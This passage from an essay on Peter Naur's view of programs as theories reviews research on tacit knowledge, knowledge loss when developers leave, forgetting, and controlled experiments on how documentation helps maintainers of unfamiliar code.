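Learning through personal contact can also be slow. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed attempts to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal rings once set vibrating. Moscow scientists had reported a "quality factor" of up to 400 million, but for about 20 years no Western laboratory got above roughly 50 million. In 1998 a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, then another week working with a Russian visitor, and still failed. The team measured more than 100 million when the visitor returned in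 1999. A team member who had worked with him later repeated the measurements at Stanford with no Russian present.

In that paper, Collins defined tacit knowledge as what people can pass on by personal contact but "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words, diagrams or instructions. The definition covers both what nobody has written and what nobody could write. He separated them more clearly nearly forty years after the laser study. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

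- Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the other person needs to hear. People can put this kind into words, at least a bit at a time.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, as with riding a bicycle. Science could in principle describe it.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people get it by taking part in that society. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it can't judge whether a loaf is acceptable. Collins thinks that nobody can make this kind explicit "as far as we can foresee".

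Collins admits that his earlier writings confused the three kinds, and says that a lot of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational. He explains that the kinds are easy to confuse because they feel the same to a person who lacks them, and the way to get any of them is to spend time with someone who has it. This undermines Naur's inference from his two cases, because the programmers who cleared up other people's difficulties in person may have known things that nobody had thought to write down, rather than things that nobody could.

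Very little of a programmer's knowledge is somatic. Much of it looks relational, including the reason for the library's Monday line and the advice that group A could put into words once it saw group B's proposals.

Some of a programmer's knowledge is collective, such as the sense that a gift card is more like money than like a discount, or that one design is simpler than another. A new team from the same society and profession will already share most of this knowledge. It is more likely to be lost when it belongs to a small group, such as one factory's idea of which alarms justify stopping the line. Even then, it survives the programmers' departure if the factory workers stay.

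The laser study applies only partly to software. A laser builder has succeeded once the laser works, whereas anyone can copy a program perfectly in seconds, and the difficulty comes when they try to change it. Source code also contains every instruction the programmer wrote, including those the programmer thought unimportant, while a physics paper has no comparable record of how to build a laser.

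### Knowledge without a knower

Naur remarks briefly that a theory in Ryle's sense seems to be an example of what the philosopher Karl Popper called "unembodied World 3 objects", and so has a defensible standing in philosophy. Popper's World 1 consists of physical objects, World 2 of mental states, and World 3 of the objective contents of thought. *Knowledge as Code* quotes Popper's view that objective knowledge is "knowledge without a knower" and that people keep it in journals, books and libraries.

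Popper's World 3 is odd support for Naur's view, because Naur also describes a program's theory as "inextricably bound to human beings" and part of each programmer's "mental possession". That sounds like World 2, Popper's world of mental states. If the theory belongs to World 3, it still exists after the team breaks up.

The word "unembodied" eases the conflict a little. It presumably means that nobody has given the object a physical form, such as a text, which leaves open whether somebody could. If World 3 knowledge does not depend on a particular knower, a second team could arrive at the same theory as the first. Naur may only have wanted to show that a theory is more than a private feeling. His other arguments don't rely on Popper, so he could have dropped the remark without weakening his case much.

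Martin Monperrus, the software researcher at KTH in Stockholm who wrote *Knowledge as Code*, explicitly uses "knowledge" in Popper's sense when he argues against Naur. His subject is knowledge that someone has written in a programming language or a machine-readable data format, and that a machine can check by running it. He lists thirteen properties that a medium for knowledge may have:

- persistence and transmissibility
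- precision and expressiveness
- inspectability, editability, provenance (a record of where each piece came from and when it changed) and composability (building on other pieces without restating them)
- executability, verifiability and reproducibility
- generativity (being an instrument for getting new knowledge) and scalability

By his count code has all thirteen, written language has seven and oral tradition has one.

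His example is a simplified program that calculates radiation doses. Its comments give the source of a physical constant and the date of a measurement. A test measures the dose at a depth of ten centimeters and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2% or more. If the machine's output drifts, the test catches it, which a printed manual could not do. Naur says little about this advantage of code. But nothing in the example explains why an error just under 2% is acceptable, or why one depth is enough.

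Monperrus concedes that goals, values and the reasons for a choice are not computations, so programmers put them in comments, which running the program does not check. He still counts code as fully expressive because he treats comments and names as part of it. As a record of reasons, then, code has the same advantages as ordinary writing under version control. Version control shows who changed a line and when, but it includes the reason only if somebody wrote it down.

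A test could confirm that the library's program sends no notices on Mondays, and it would still pass after the library bought its scanning slot. Monperrus argues that code, unlike a book, reveals outdated knowledge because a test fails. That is true only of knowledge that a test compares with the world. If the staff's schedule were in a data file, a test could compare the Monday line with it. Programmers can therefore turn some reasons into checks, but someone has to know those reasons first.

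None of the thirteen properties concerns rejected alternatives. A comment can mention them, and version control keeps designs that somebody committed and later removed, but neither records an idea that a team dismissed in conversation. The logs of AI coding agents may preserve more of these alternatives. Monperrus examined 29,260 sessions of the agents he used, and about a quarter of the lines of code they wrote were in probes, small programs that they ran once and never saved. The logs keep these probes and their results, so they contain some of the failed attempts that are missing from the finished code.

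He measured how much of the code contained observed values, how much of it was tests, and whether old results still held. Of 41 repositories that agents had written entirely, 33 had no test suite. These measurements don't test Naur's claim, because he did not ask whether a newcomer could use the code to justify a design or change it well. He and Naur can both be right about a good deal, since he is describing what a text can hold and Naur is describing what a person can do.

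### Programs written for readers

Donald Knuth's "literate programming", which he presented in 1984, was a more direct attempt to put a theory into words. He wanted programmers to concentrate on "explaining to human beings what we want a computer to do". The programmer writes an essay with the code embedded in it, in whatever order suits the explanation. One tool extracts the code for the computer, and another produces a document for people to read.

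Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, describes Knuth's view, that good prose is a highly effective way to convey a program's theory, as a school of thought that competes with Naur's. Burke reports that Knuth's idea influenced much research and many tools, but software development never really centered on prose as he had envisioned. That doesn't refute Knuth, since programmers may have found such prose too much work. Burke has built a new literate programming system for people and AI agents, but leaves its experimental evaluation to future work.

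Better evidence comes from Unix, an operating system that programmers at Bell Labs wrote. In 1977 John Lions, a lecturer at the University of New South Wales, wrote a commentary on its source code for his students. Salon (1999) describes two slender volumes, one with the code and one with the commentary. Lions chose Unix partly because it was far easier to read than IBM's systems. Greg Rose, a former student, remembered him saying that the only other big programs students saw were their own, and that Unix was at least written well.

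Western Electric, which owned the code, tried to suppress the book, and only license holders were supposed to see it. According to Publishers Weekly (1999), people passed around barely legible fifth- and sixth-generation photocopies. The wiki article *A Commentary on the UNIX Operating System* says that thousands of computer science students shared copies, and that some met after hours to discuss the book because they could not study it in class. In 1996, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, still called it the best exposition of how a "real" operating system works (quoted in Softpanorama).

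Lions had not written Unix, but he understood it well enough that his explanation satisfied someone who had. If he learned it mainly from the code and the manuals, at least one outsider built a good theory of a program from texts. His readers also seem to have learned a lot, most of them presumably without meeting him or the people at Bell Labs.

This is a limited counterexample to the idea that no text can convey much of a program's theory. Lions printed fewer than 10,000 lines of code, chosen for their clarity, while each of Naur's monitoring systems had 200,000. His first readers also had him as a teacher, and some later readers could learn from each other. Nobody seems to have measured what they understood. The people who treasured their photocopies are also the ones the book helped, and there is no record of how many others gave up on it. These accounts also don't establish that reading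 the book made anyone better at changing Unix, the ability Naur cared about most.

Lions's book also gives some support to the claim that writing a theory down takes too much work. The book covered only the Sixth Edition of Unix, and AT&T announced Version 7 in June 1979, two years after Lions wrote the book. To keep the commentary accurate, somebody would have had to study each new version and revise the book.

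## What is lost when the developers of a system leave?

Naur relied on two anecdotes. Researchers have since studied staff turnover more systematically, by interviewing the people who stay behind and by searching the histories of software projects for signs of damage. The interviews give a better idea of what is lost. The project histories cover many more departures, but they mostly record what people typed, so researchers have to guess what those people knew.

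### What the remaining staff could not find out

Robillard (2021), in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies. Seventeen worked in the maintenance department of a multinational, and the other ten at two small firms. He asked them beforehand to think of times when they had needed information that only a few colleagues had, or that somebody had forgotten or lost. From the interviews, he identified 41 situations in which a team had lost some of its knowledge because someone left.

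The missing knowledge was often the reason for something in the system. This belongs to Naur's second ability, explaining why each part of a program is the way it is. One manager described looking at code and wondering what its author had been trying to do. A developer wanted to know why the original team had ignored certain things, which is a question about rejected alternatives.

After the original developers left, the maintainers could not relate the program to the world. When a customer complained about the software's behavior, they could see what the code did but not whether the code or the customer was right. The documentation described the feature, but the complaint might involve a subtlety that only the original designer could judge. As a result, small changes took a lot of work, and one developer had to consult several development teams and former product owners to write a one-line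 correction.

Some of the knowledge was easy to recover. A retired colleague used his free time to write down what his successors ought to know. An executive asked a departing developer to identify and explain the relevant code changes, and the team kept using these as a model. An architect said that if a document explained the feature, "then we have no problem". In Collins's terms, this knowledge was relational, since people could put it into words when asked.

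But documents can disappear along with people. At the multinational, recordings of one developer's explanations were lost in the cleanup after that person left. Other teams rebuilt the knowledge they needed by reading old incident reports and debugging. Several reported success, though the work was slow and stressful, and customers sometimes had to wait.

Robillard also found that leaving the company was not the same as becoming unavailable. Some people who left gave out their phone numbers and still answered questions. Others only moved to another team, but were too busy to reply or no longer remembered the system.

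Robillard asked about losses, so his interviews can't show how often a departure does no harm. All the accounts of guessing at a programmer's intent came from the multinational, so such guessing may be less of a problem in small firms. But someone at one of the small firms called missing guidance their "number one issue" and said the firm's reviewers asked for a comment wherever code had no obvious purpose.

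### Counting the lines that leavers wrote

To measure knowledge loss across a whole project, researchers usually use authorship data from version control as a proxy for what developers know. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Rigby, Zhu and colleagues studied Google's Chrome browser and a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. They counted a file as abandoned when people who had since left were the last to edit at least 90% of its lines.

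At Avaya, an average of 209 files became abandoned each quarter, but the losses were very uneven. The median was 130, and the expected loss in the worst 5% of quarters was 797, or 3.8 times the mean. The estimate of 797 is shaky. *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* (Nassif and Robillard, 2017) reports that the Avaya data covered only eight quarters, and 5% of that is less than half a quarter, so the estimate depends on a smooth curve drawn through eight points.

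Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including Linux and Chromium, the code Chrome is built on. They mostly found the same pattern of many small losses and a few very large ones. In seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more. Perhaps nobody dared to change these files, but they may also have worked and needed no changes.

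Most abandoned files that found a new maintainer went to someone with experience. Wilson (2021), in a review with the same title as the original paper, quotes its finding that 81% of the developers who took over a file at Avaya had at least a year of experience, and often many more. In Chrome the figure was 54%, and newcomers in their first quarter on the project adopted only 16% of the files. So an abandoned file often passed to someone who already knew the surrounding system and may have known part of that file's theory.

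Rigby and colleagues also simulated departures by choosing the leavers at random. The simulated losses were larger than the projects' actual losses, probably because the people who have written the most code are less likely to leave. Estimates of the "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose loss would seriously harm a project's maintenance, can therefore exaggerate the danger if they treat everyone as equally likely to leave.

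### What authorship misses

Suppose Anna wrote 92 of the 100 lines in a file of the library's overdue-notice program, and Ben wrote the other eight. When Anna leaves, the file counts as abandoned. Ben then corrects the indentation on five of her lines. Version control now lists him as the last person to edit them, so Anna's share falls to 87% and the file counts as recovered, although Ben has learned nothing about it.

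The measure can also count a file as abandoned when someone who understands it remains. If Ben reviewed all of Anna's changes before the library used them, he may know exactly why the program sends nothing on Mondays, but the file still counts as abandoned when she leaves. Nassif and Robillard acknowledge that authorship overlooks people such as reviewers, who may know a module in detail without writing much of it. They also point out that the measure gives a line with only a bracket as much weight as a complete statement.

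A different way of calculating authorship would probably not help much. *Identifying Source Code File Experts* (2022) compares three such techniques on eight open-source and two private repositories, and all three were about equally good at identifying a file's maintainers. A manager can use that result to find whom to ask, but it doesn't show how much of the answer that person can still give or whether anybody else knows it.

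*Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (Hajari, Malmir and colleagues, 2023) counts reviewers, as well as authors, as people who know the code. It uses the history of over 80,000 reviews in five large projects to simulate a system that sends some reviews to people who don't yet know the code, so that fewer files depend on one person. In the simulation, this reduced the number of files at risk from turnover by 28%. The simulation assumes that anyone who reviews a file comes to know it, even if they only glance at the change before approving it. Still, review is a plausible way to pass on a theory, because the reviewer can ask the author for reasons while the author is still there.

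Another approach is to look at what people discuss. *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (Shafiq, Mayr-Dorn and colleagues, 2022) analyzed about 300,000 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) and 1.3 million comments from 518 open-source projects. The study used a statistical model to group related words into "concepts" and identified the "keepers" of each concept from their part in the discussions. When a keeper left abruptly, the team's familiarity with that concept tended to fall. Discussions are more likely than lines of code to include reasons, but the method cannot detect what people know and never write about, so part of the fall may only reflect the departure of someone who commented often.

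### Bugs after departures

If departures destroy useful knowledge, we might expect more bugs afterwards. Audris Mockus tested this in 2010 on a large software project. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011) reports that code was more likely to have defects that customers noticed if people had recently left the organization that worked on it. The arrival of newcomers made no such difference, perhaps because they got simple tasks at first. Mockus's measures of organizational change, which included departures, explained over 20% of the variation in how prone code was to faults, but the code's technical complexity mattered more.

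This fits Naur's view, but the project was at Avaya at a time when layoffs were common and the company was experimenting with outsourcing (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015, *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*). Either the layoffs or the outsourcing could have led to bugs by lowering morale or overworking the remaining staff, even if the people who left had taken no important knowledge with them.

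Donadelli's thesis, *The impact of knowledge loss on software projects*, applied Mockus's model to Chrome and got the opposite result. Chrome had fewer defects after release when more developers left, and also when more joined. The number of people coming and going probably reflects something else about the project at the time, since departures are unlikely to have improved the browser by themselves. If so, the same may be true of Avaya.

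In a third study, *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015) found no effect of departures. They divided Angular.JS, Ansible, Jenkins, JQuery and Rails into 184 modules and identified 719 bug fixes by hand, because automatic methods made too many mistakes. For each module, they compared the number of fixes relative to its size with the amount of code that newcomers, leavers and long-term developers had changed in the preceding months.

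The activity of developers who left had no statistically clear relation to bug fixes in any of the five projects. In Angular.JS, most of that activity came from one major contributor, who was inactive for the six months before version 1.0.0. Modules this person had worked on more did not clearly need more fixes. More activity by newcomers was associated with more fixes in three of the projects, the reverse of Mockus's finding.

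Newcomers might cause bugs because they lack the theory of the program. But in four of the five projects, modules also needed more fixes where long-term developers, who presumably had the theory, had been more active. Perhaps code that changes a lot has more bugs, whoever changes it. Foucault and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically and could not.

Bug counts are a poor test of Naur's argument. They would include the gift-card program's tax error, but not a patch that gives the right answer while making the next change harder. Group A complained mainly about patches like that. A project could lose much of its theory and go years without an increase in bugs, especially if its new maintainers are cautious and change very little.

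### Forgetting without leaving

People can also lose a program's theory without leaving the job. In 2018, Jacob Krüger and colleagues asked developers from ten open-source repositories how familiar they were with particular files, to test whether memory of code follows the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve. The curve describes how memories fade with time unless people refresh them. According to the summary in *Breaks and Code Quality* (2023), the curve seemed to apply, and repeated work on a file was strongly related to familiarity. An earlier study of 19 Java developers by Thomas Fritz and colleagues also found that those who worked on a file regularly knew it better.

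*Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022) objects that because the developers in Krüger's survey judged their own memories, the survey measures only how much they think they have forgotten. It proposes a controlled experiment in which people see code at different intervals. Someone who feels unfamiliar with a file may still be able to work on it. They might forget every function name but remember why the design has two parts, and for Naur's purposes, remembering the reason for the design matters more.

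In some cases from Robillard's interviews, the forgetting did cause trouble. An architect expected that a developer who had built a feature ten years earlier would have no idea what he was talking about. Another developer asked for help with an old system from a colleague, who took the time to look but could not remember it at all. At one of the small firms, a client cut a project from four full-time developers to eight hours a month. The firm kept the project but found it had forgotten information that nobody had written down during the busy period.

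That last loss did not require anyone to leave. It fits Naur's remark about close and continuous work with a program, but is harder to reconcile with his definition of a dead program, because this team lost some of the theory without dissolving. Authorship data would also miss this loss, because a line written ten years ago by someone still on the project counts as known.

### Past failures at a space research center

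Forgetting and turnover may do the most damage when knowledge comes from rare events. For *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers at a national space research center, in a flight-software department that supports around 15 space missions. The study also drew on five earlier interviews at other organizations where software failures can be serious, in fields such as defense and healthcare.

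Six of the ten engineers described losing knowledge of failures because people kept joining and leaving. One asked how anyone could train a team that changed every six months. Another had joined under a senior colleague who then left, and said that "so much knowledge was just gone within seconds".

A past failure can explain a piece of code, much as the book slot explained the library's Monday line. Engineers who don't know that a mission once went wrong without a certain check may leave that check out of the next system. They may also spend time diagnosing a problem a colleague has already solved. The most senior engineer recalled a project manager calling in despair because a satellite would not start. The engineer recognized the problem because somebody had fixed it three months earlier.

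All the interviewees named this same engineer as the person they went to with problems. This worked as long as people asked, but it left the department heavily dependent on one person's memory. Half of the interviewees said that nobody wrote down the lessons from failures. The others described notes scattered across wikis, code changes and meeting minutes, which colleagues often couldn't find or didn't know about.

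Turnover was only part of the problem, because some failures could have recurred even if nobody had left. All ten had seen the same kinds of failure return, including some that a team had discussed only months before and then forgotten. They also complained of too little time, and in some cases a team fixed a bug without telling the other teams.

In one case, a team wrote a guideline after a repeated failure. According to an engineer, later recruits followed it, so the problem did not come back. This shows that a short document can preserve a useful part of what a team has learned from experience, though the recruits needed only to know what to avoid and might not have been able to adapt the guideline to a new situation.

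Two of the ten engineers interviewed also coauthored the study, although they took no part in collecting or coding the data. The researchers did not count failures or compare stable teams with changing ones, so the link between turnover and repeated failures is the engineers' own explanation. Their explanation is credible because they could often describe what they had needed to know and who had known it.

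### Losing everyone at once

Naur's claim about dead programs concerns the loss of a whole team, not of one programmer. The best test would compare similar programs that lost the same number of people, some all at once and others gradually enough for the old staff to train the new. None of the turnover studies above made this comparison. In the five projects that Foucault and colleagues examined, no module was left to newcomers alone. Their finding that departures did no clear harm is therefore weak evidence about dead programs, and Naur might have expected it when enough experienced people remain.

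In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino and colleagues (2019) studied how often projects survived after losing all the developers in their truck factor, and what led new developers to take them over. Some projects did survive, which counts against a crude reading of Naur in which losing the main developers is always fatal.

It is weaker evidence against what Naur actually wrote. Researchers generally calculate truck factors from authorship, so a project that has lost all its "main developers" may still have reviewers or occasional contributors who know it well. A project can also survive, in that somebody still maintains it, while its design deteriorates. The compiler in Naur's first story had maintainers after group A's help ended, and it might have looked healthy on a chart of activity for years.

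Others object that open-source communities can retain knowledge while individuals come and go. *Myth* (2024) rejects as a myth the claim that losing core developers is a critical issue for these communities. It cites a study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break, and 45% stopped contributing for a year or more. Those who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back. A developer who returns after a year will have forgotten some things but will still be familiar with the code.

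In the five projects that Foucault and colleagues studied, at least 80% of the developers at any time were either arriving or leaving. If each of them had taken away an essential part of the theory, these projects could hardly have lasted. The continuity came from a small group. Only 8% to 19% of developers stayed from one six-month period to the next, and nearly all of the 50 most persistent had a financial interest in the project, such as a job at a company that owned or used it. Seven of the top ten developers at Angular.JS worked for Google. A community like this may withstand the loss of volunteers but still be vulnerable if one employer reassigns its staff.

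Naur could accept most of this objection, because a community that reviews newcomers' code and answers their questions is doing roughly what he recommended. He would disagree only with the claim that a community could lose everyone who understood a program and still recover the original theory from the files.

Even if projects that lose all their developers fare worse, the departures may not be the cause. Developers often leave because a project is already failing, its users have moved to a competitor, or the company that paid for it has lost interest. Such a project would probably decline even if its developers had written down everything they knew. A popular project attracts new maintainers more easily, and many of them will have used the program for years. They already know a good deal about what it is for, which is part of its theory, before they read the code.

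## How much do documents help people who take over unfamiliar code?

Group B, the second team in Naur's compiler story, had both the documents and advice from the compiler's developers, so the story can't show how much the documents helped on their own. An experiment can isolate their effect by giving two groups the same unfamiliar program and the same changes to make, but giving only one group the documents.

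### Experiments with and without documents

In 1997 Eirik Tryggeseth, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, had over 30 people plan a change to a 2,700-line program that had no comments. All of them got the code, a presentation, a demonstration, and some sample input and output. Half also got the requirements, the design documents, a test report and the user manual. According to a summary by HCi, a company that sells documentation services, the people without these documents spent 21.5% longer understanding the code. Those with the documents also did better on a test of their understanding of the program and designed better changes. Participants wrote their changes as pseudocode, an informal outline of code, so nobody could test them by running them.

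This was an easy test for documentation, because the other group had no written explanation of the code, not even comments. In *Two Controlled Experiments Assessing the Usefulness of Design Pattern Information*, Prechelt, Unger and colleagues (1997) set a harder one. To two programs of about 360 and 560 lines that already had plenty of comments, they added 18 and 14 lines respectively, naming the design patterns in the code. A design pattern is a proven solution to a common design problem, with a name that many programmers know. In the Observer pattern, for example, several parts of a program register to be notified when some data changes.

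At the University of Karlsruhe, 74 students changed both programs on paper, one with the extra comments and one without. In the first program, 15 of the 38 students who had the comments solved the main task correctly, compared with 7 of the 36 who did not. Those with the comments took slightly longer on average, partly because wrong answers were quick to write when students could not test them on a computer. In the second program, a phone book, about as many students succeeded with the comments as without, but those who had them took 51.5 minutes instead of 57.9. Both improvements were on the edge of statistical significance, but they came from only a few lines of text.

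Prechelt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 22 students at Washington University in St. Louis, who worked at computers. The comments saved time on the first program (52 minutes instead of 68), though only eight students were left in each group. On the phone book program, almost nobody found a correct solution, with or without the comments. Naming a pattern in a comment helps only readers who already know the pattern. These students had never built an Observer, and Prechelt and colleagues suggest that the comments may be worthless to such readers.

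*Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) tested a similar kind of note. Participants who were given code with labels naming its algorithms understood the programs better than those who had the same code without labels.

The Unified Modeling Language (UML) is a standard notation for drawing software designs. Its class diagrams show a program's parts and how they are connected, and its sequence diagrams show which part calls which, and in what order. In *The Impact of UML Documentation on Software Maintenance*, Arisholm, Briand and colleagues (2005) had students change two small programs of roughly 300 to 350 lines each, one for a cash machine and one for a hot-drinks vending machine. Every student got commented code and a short description of the system, and some also got UML diagrams.

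In Oslo, 20 students took part, and nine of them had diagrams. The diagrams made no clear difference to the first three tasks. The fourth task was to make the vending machine check that it had all the ingredients for a drink. Of the students with diagrams, 89% got this right, compared with 46% of the others.

Nearly 80 students took part in Ottawa, each doing some tasks with diagrams and some without. The ingredients task showed no benefit this time, perhaps because at least half the students in each group passed every test. A benefit appeared only in a harder task, letting customers mix their own drinks. The median student passed 5 of the 12 tests with diagrams and none without. Students with diagrams also spent over 20 minutes less on the code, but updating the diagrams took up the time they had saved.

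Arisholm and colleagues left 11 students out of the statistical comparisons for Ottawa because they had diagrams but did not hand in updated versions, which suggested to the researchers that they had hardly used them. The remaining students with diagrams had grades similar to those of the comparison group. But struggling students may have run out of time for the diagrams, and leaving them out would make the diagrams look more useful than they were.

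The Ottawa experiment also tested something close to Naur's third ability, fitting a new demand into the existing design. The researchers worked out which parts of the program a good solution would add or change, and counted the changes that students made anywhere else. On the hardest task, about 41% of the solutions by students without diagrams included at least one such change, and none of the solutions by students with diagrams did. Group A had made a similar complaint when it reviewed group B's plans for the compiler.

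It is less clear how the diagrams helped. In interviews, only two of the nine Oslo students who had diagrams said they had used them to find where to change the code. Four had ignored them until the code was finished. But all nine had to update the diagrams after each task, and they had already updated those for the vending machine twice before they reached the ingredients task. Arisholm and colleagues think the updating helped the students learn the design. If so, some of the benefit came from writing documents, and a newcomer who received finished diagrams would not get that benefit.

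Three years later, Dzidek, Arisholm and Briand, in *A Realistic Empirical Evaluation of the Costs and Benefits of UML*, tested professional developers on a real system over a longer period. Changes by developers who had UML diagrams scored 54% higher for correctness. Design quality was only 7% better and development took 14% longer, and either difference could easily be due to chance. But on the first change, design quality was 56% better. Perhaps the diagrams helped most while the code was new to everyone, and the developers without them caught up as they worked.

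Researchers disagree about who benefits most from documents. In Tryggeseth's experiment, the most skilled programmers did. HCi adds that good and poor programmers did equally bad work without documents, and concludes that hiring the best people is a waste if they get no documents. About 15 people in each group is thin evidence for that conclusion. In Ottawa, the diagrams did not help students with high grades significantly more than students with low grades.

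### What the experiments left out

These results show that accurate documents are better than none, at least for difficult changes. This is consistent with Naur's claim that documents are not enough. Testing that claim would require a third group that could also question the program's author, and none of these experiments had one. The Ottawa results give some idea of how far documents fall short, since the median student with diagrams still failed 7 of the 12 tests on the hardest task.

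The experiments hardly tested the ability to relate a program to the world. Arisholm and colleagues gave every student a precise specification of each change, with an example of the correct output. For the online shop and its gift cards, this would mean telling the programmers that the customer owes €52. They would still have to find the right place in the code, but somebody else would have done the harder part of working out what a gift card is.

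No one had to justify the existing design either. UML diagrams show how a program fits together but contain little about why it was designed that way. A pattern's name suggests a reason, because each pattern solves a known kind of problem, but it doesn't show why the programmer had that problem or which other solutions they rejected.

Participants may also finish a task without understanding the code, as *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns. The Karlsruhe students could solve part of the phone-book task by imitating a similar class already in the program. A correct change is therefore weak evidence that somebody has the theory of a program, especially when the program is small and the change resembles existing code.

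Most of the programs were short enough to read in one sitting. Prechelt et al. and Arisholm et al. both expect documents to help more with larger programs, where a reader who knows what to skip saves more time. That is plausible, but the documents for a large system are long too, and Group B overlooked facilities that its documents discussed at length. The documents in the experiments were also all correct, and the participants had no reason to doubt them.

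Most of the participants were students, and each task took a few hours at most. *Towards the First Code Contribution* (2024) distinguishes newcomers, who are new to a project, from novices, who are new to programming. Many people who take over real systems are newcomers with long programming experience, and they might need the documents less or get more out of them. Naur was also concerned with what happens to a design over ten years of changes. Prechelt and colleagues mention early signs that pattern comments may slow the decay of a design, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

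### What developers look for

Field studies can show what is missing from real documents. In *Maintaining Mental Models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) interviewed 11 developers at Microsoft and surveyed many more. Of 19 possible problems, developers most often rated understanding the reasons behind a piece of code as serious (66%). Understanding code that someone else wrote was a serious problem for 56%, compared with 17% for code they had written themselves a while ago. For these developers, forgetting seems to be a smaller problem than taking over other people's work.

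A second survey asked more specific questions. In it, 82% of developers said it took a lot of effort to find out why code was written the way it was, 69% said the same about how it works, and 62% about what it is trying to accomplish. In addition, 73% found it hard to tell whether code was meant as a temporary workaround. Someone who doesn't know this may spend years working around a patch that its author expected to delete. Both surveys had response rates below 20%, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

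These developers began with the code. Of the time they spent understanding it, 42% was spent reading the source and another 20% using a debugger, which lets them stop a running program and inspect it. If that failed, they usually asked a colleague instead of looking in the documents. Design documents were on internal websites without a usable search function, and a developer who found a document could not be sure that it still matched the code. Search has presumably improved since then, but it doesn't help when nobody wrote down the reasons behind the code.

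One developer's story shows an advantage of asking a person. He followed an error into code that he did not understand and was not responsible for, so he went to the office of a colleague who was working on a feature that touched the code and asked about the reasons behind it. He made a change based on what he had learned, found that it would not work, and went back with a new question, which he could not have asked before the attempt failed. A document would have contained the answer only if its writer had foreseen that question.

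For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) watched 17 Microsoft developers at work for about 90 minutes each and recorded what they tried to find out. *The Next IDE* (Venolia, 2010) reports that the developers turned to a source of information 302 times, including coworkers 83 times, documentation 22 times and specifications 16 times. These figures slightly understate how useful documents were, because in about a quarter of the cases where developers turned to coworkers, they wanted to know what their colleagues were working on, which no document about the program would have told them.

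Three of the questions that Ko and colleagues recorded correspond roughly to Naur's three abilities:

- "What is the program supposed to do?" is about relating the program to the world. Developers postponed or gave up 15% of these searches. One shouted across the hall to ask whether "B" was allowed in a license key, while another checked the specification to see in which languages a certain key should appear.
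- "Why was this code implemented this way?" is about justification. Developers postponed or gave up 44% of these searches, and several more were unfinished when the session ended.
- "What are the implications of this change?" is about changing the program. Developers got an answer every time, nearly always from a coworker.

The last result may be too favorable. Ko and colleagues did not check whether the coworkers' answers were right, and in a separate survey, developers said that information about the implications of a change was fairly hard to get and of doubtful accuracy. A postponed search may still succeed if the person who knows the answer is only away for an hour, but it fails if that person has left the company.

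Much of this fits Naur's account, since most design knowledge in these teams was in people's heads. But developers who found the right colleague often got what they needed in a few minutes of conversation, so people could put much of the missing knowledge into words when asked.

### Why the reasons stay unwritten

LaToza and colleagues found that developers who had just learned the reason for a piece of code very rarely added a comment to spare the next person the same search. Even a one-line comment meant checking out the file, editing it and submitting it, which could involve a review and a run of the tests. Some developers felt they did not know enough to put the explanation permanently into the code. Others worried that colleagues would treat them as the expert on that code if a comment appeared under their name.

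Teams also lose the reasons for their decisions by not recording them at the time. One developer told Ko and colleagues that after long design meetings ended in agreement, "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that". Some of the reasons were in emails, bug reports and personal notebooks, where few people would think to look.

The evidence conflicts on how well teams maintain the documents they write. In the interviews, developers said they wrote design documents to organize their thoughts and get comments, and almost never updated them. In the survey, developers said their teams kept 51% of such documents up to date. LaToza and colleagues could not reconcile the two accounts. Even if the survey figure is correct, a reader who opens a design document has about an even chance of finding it outdated, and may have to read the code anyway to tell. The figure was higher, 61%,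 for documents about the boundary between two teams. People on another team can't as easily ask the developers in person, so they need accurate documents more.

Venolia proposes a simple rule for deciding what to record. A note is worth writing if

cost of recording < cost of future searches

Suppose that a note takes five minutes to write, and that one note in ten ever becomes useful. While the author is still on the team, a colleague who lacks the note can ask, which costs each of them ten minutes. The note then saves an average of two minutes (a tenth of 20) and isn't worth writing. If the author has left, the colleague may need two working days, or 960 minutes, to work out the reason. The note then saves an average of 96 minutes. If p is the probability that the author will have left by the time someone needs the reason, the note pays for itself when

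5 < 0.1 × [20(1 − p) + 960p]

which is true if p is more than about 3%.

The figures are invented, but they show how a team can save time every week by not writing things down and still lose a lot of time when people leave. The person who writes a note also does all the work, while somebody else benefits, perhaps years later. The calculation leaves out the work of keeping notes correct and the harm done by wrong ones, both of which count against recording everything. Ko and colleagues suggest that teams might do better to record design knowledge when somebody asks for it. At least one person then needs the answer, and whoever gives it has already put it into words.

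This approach works only while someone is there to answer. It also misses questions that nobody thinks to ask, such as whether the library still has a reason to send no notices on Mondays. Software could instead try to recover reasons from old bug reports and change histories, but Venolia warns that these archives are biased and full of errors, so the results might misinform people.

### Handing over in person

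Newcomers to the Microsoft teams had help from people as well as documents. According to LaToza and colleagues, a newcomer often got a mentor, usually the "team historian", the person who had known the code longest. Newcomers rarely explored the code without guidance. Teams gave them low-risk bugs to fix as an introduction to the code, and colleagues reviewed their early changes with extra care. This is close to what Naur recommended.

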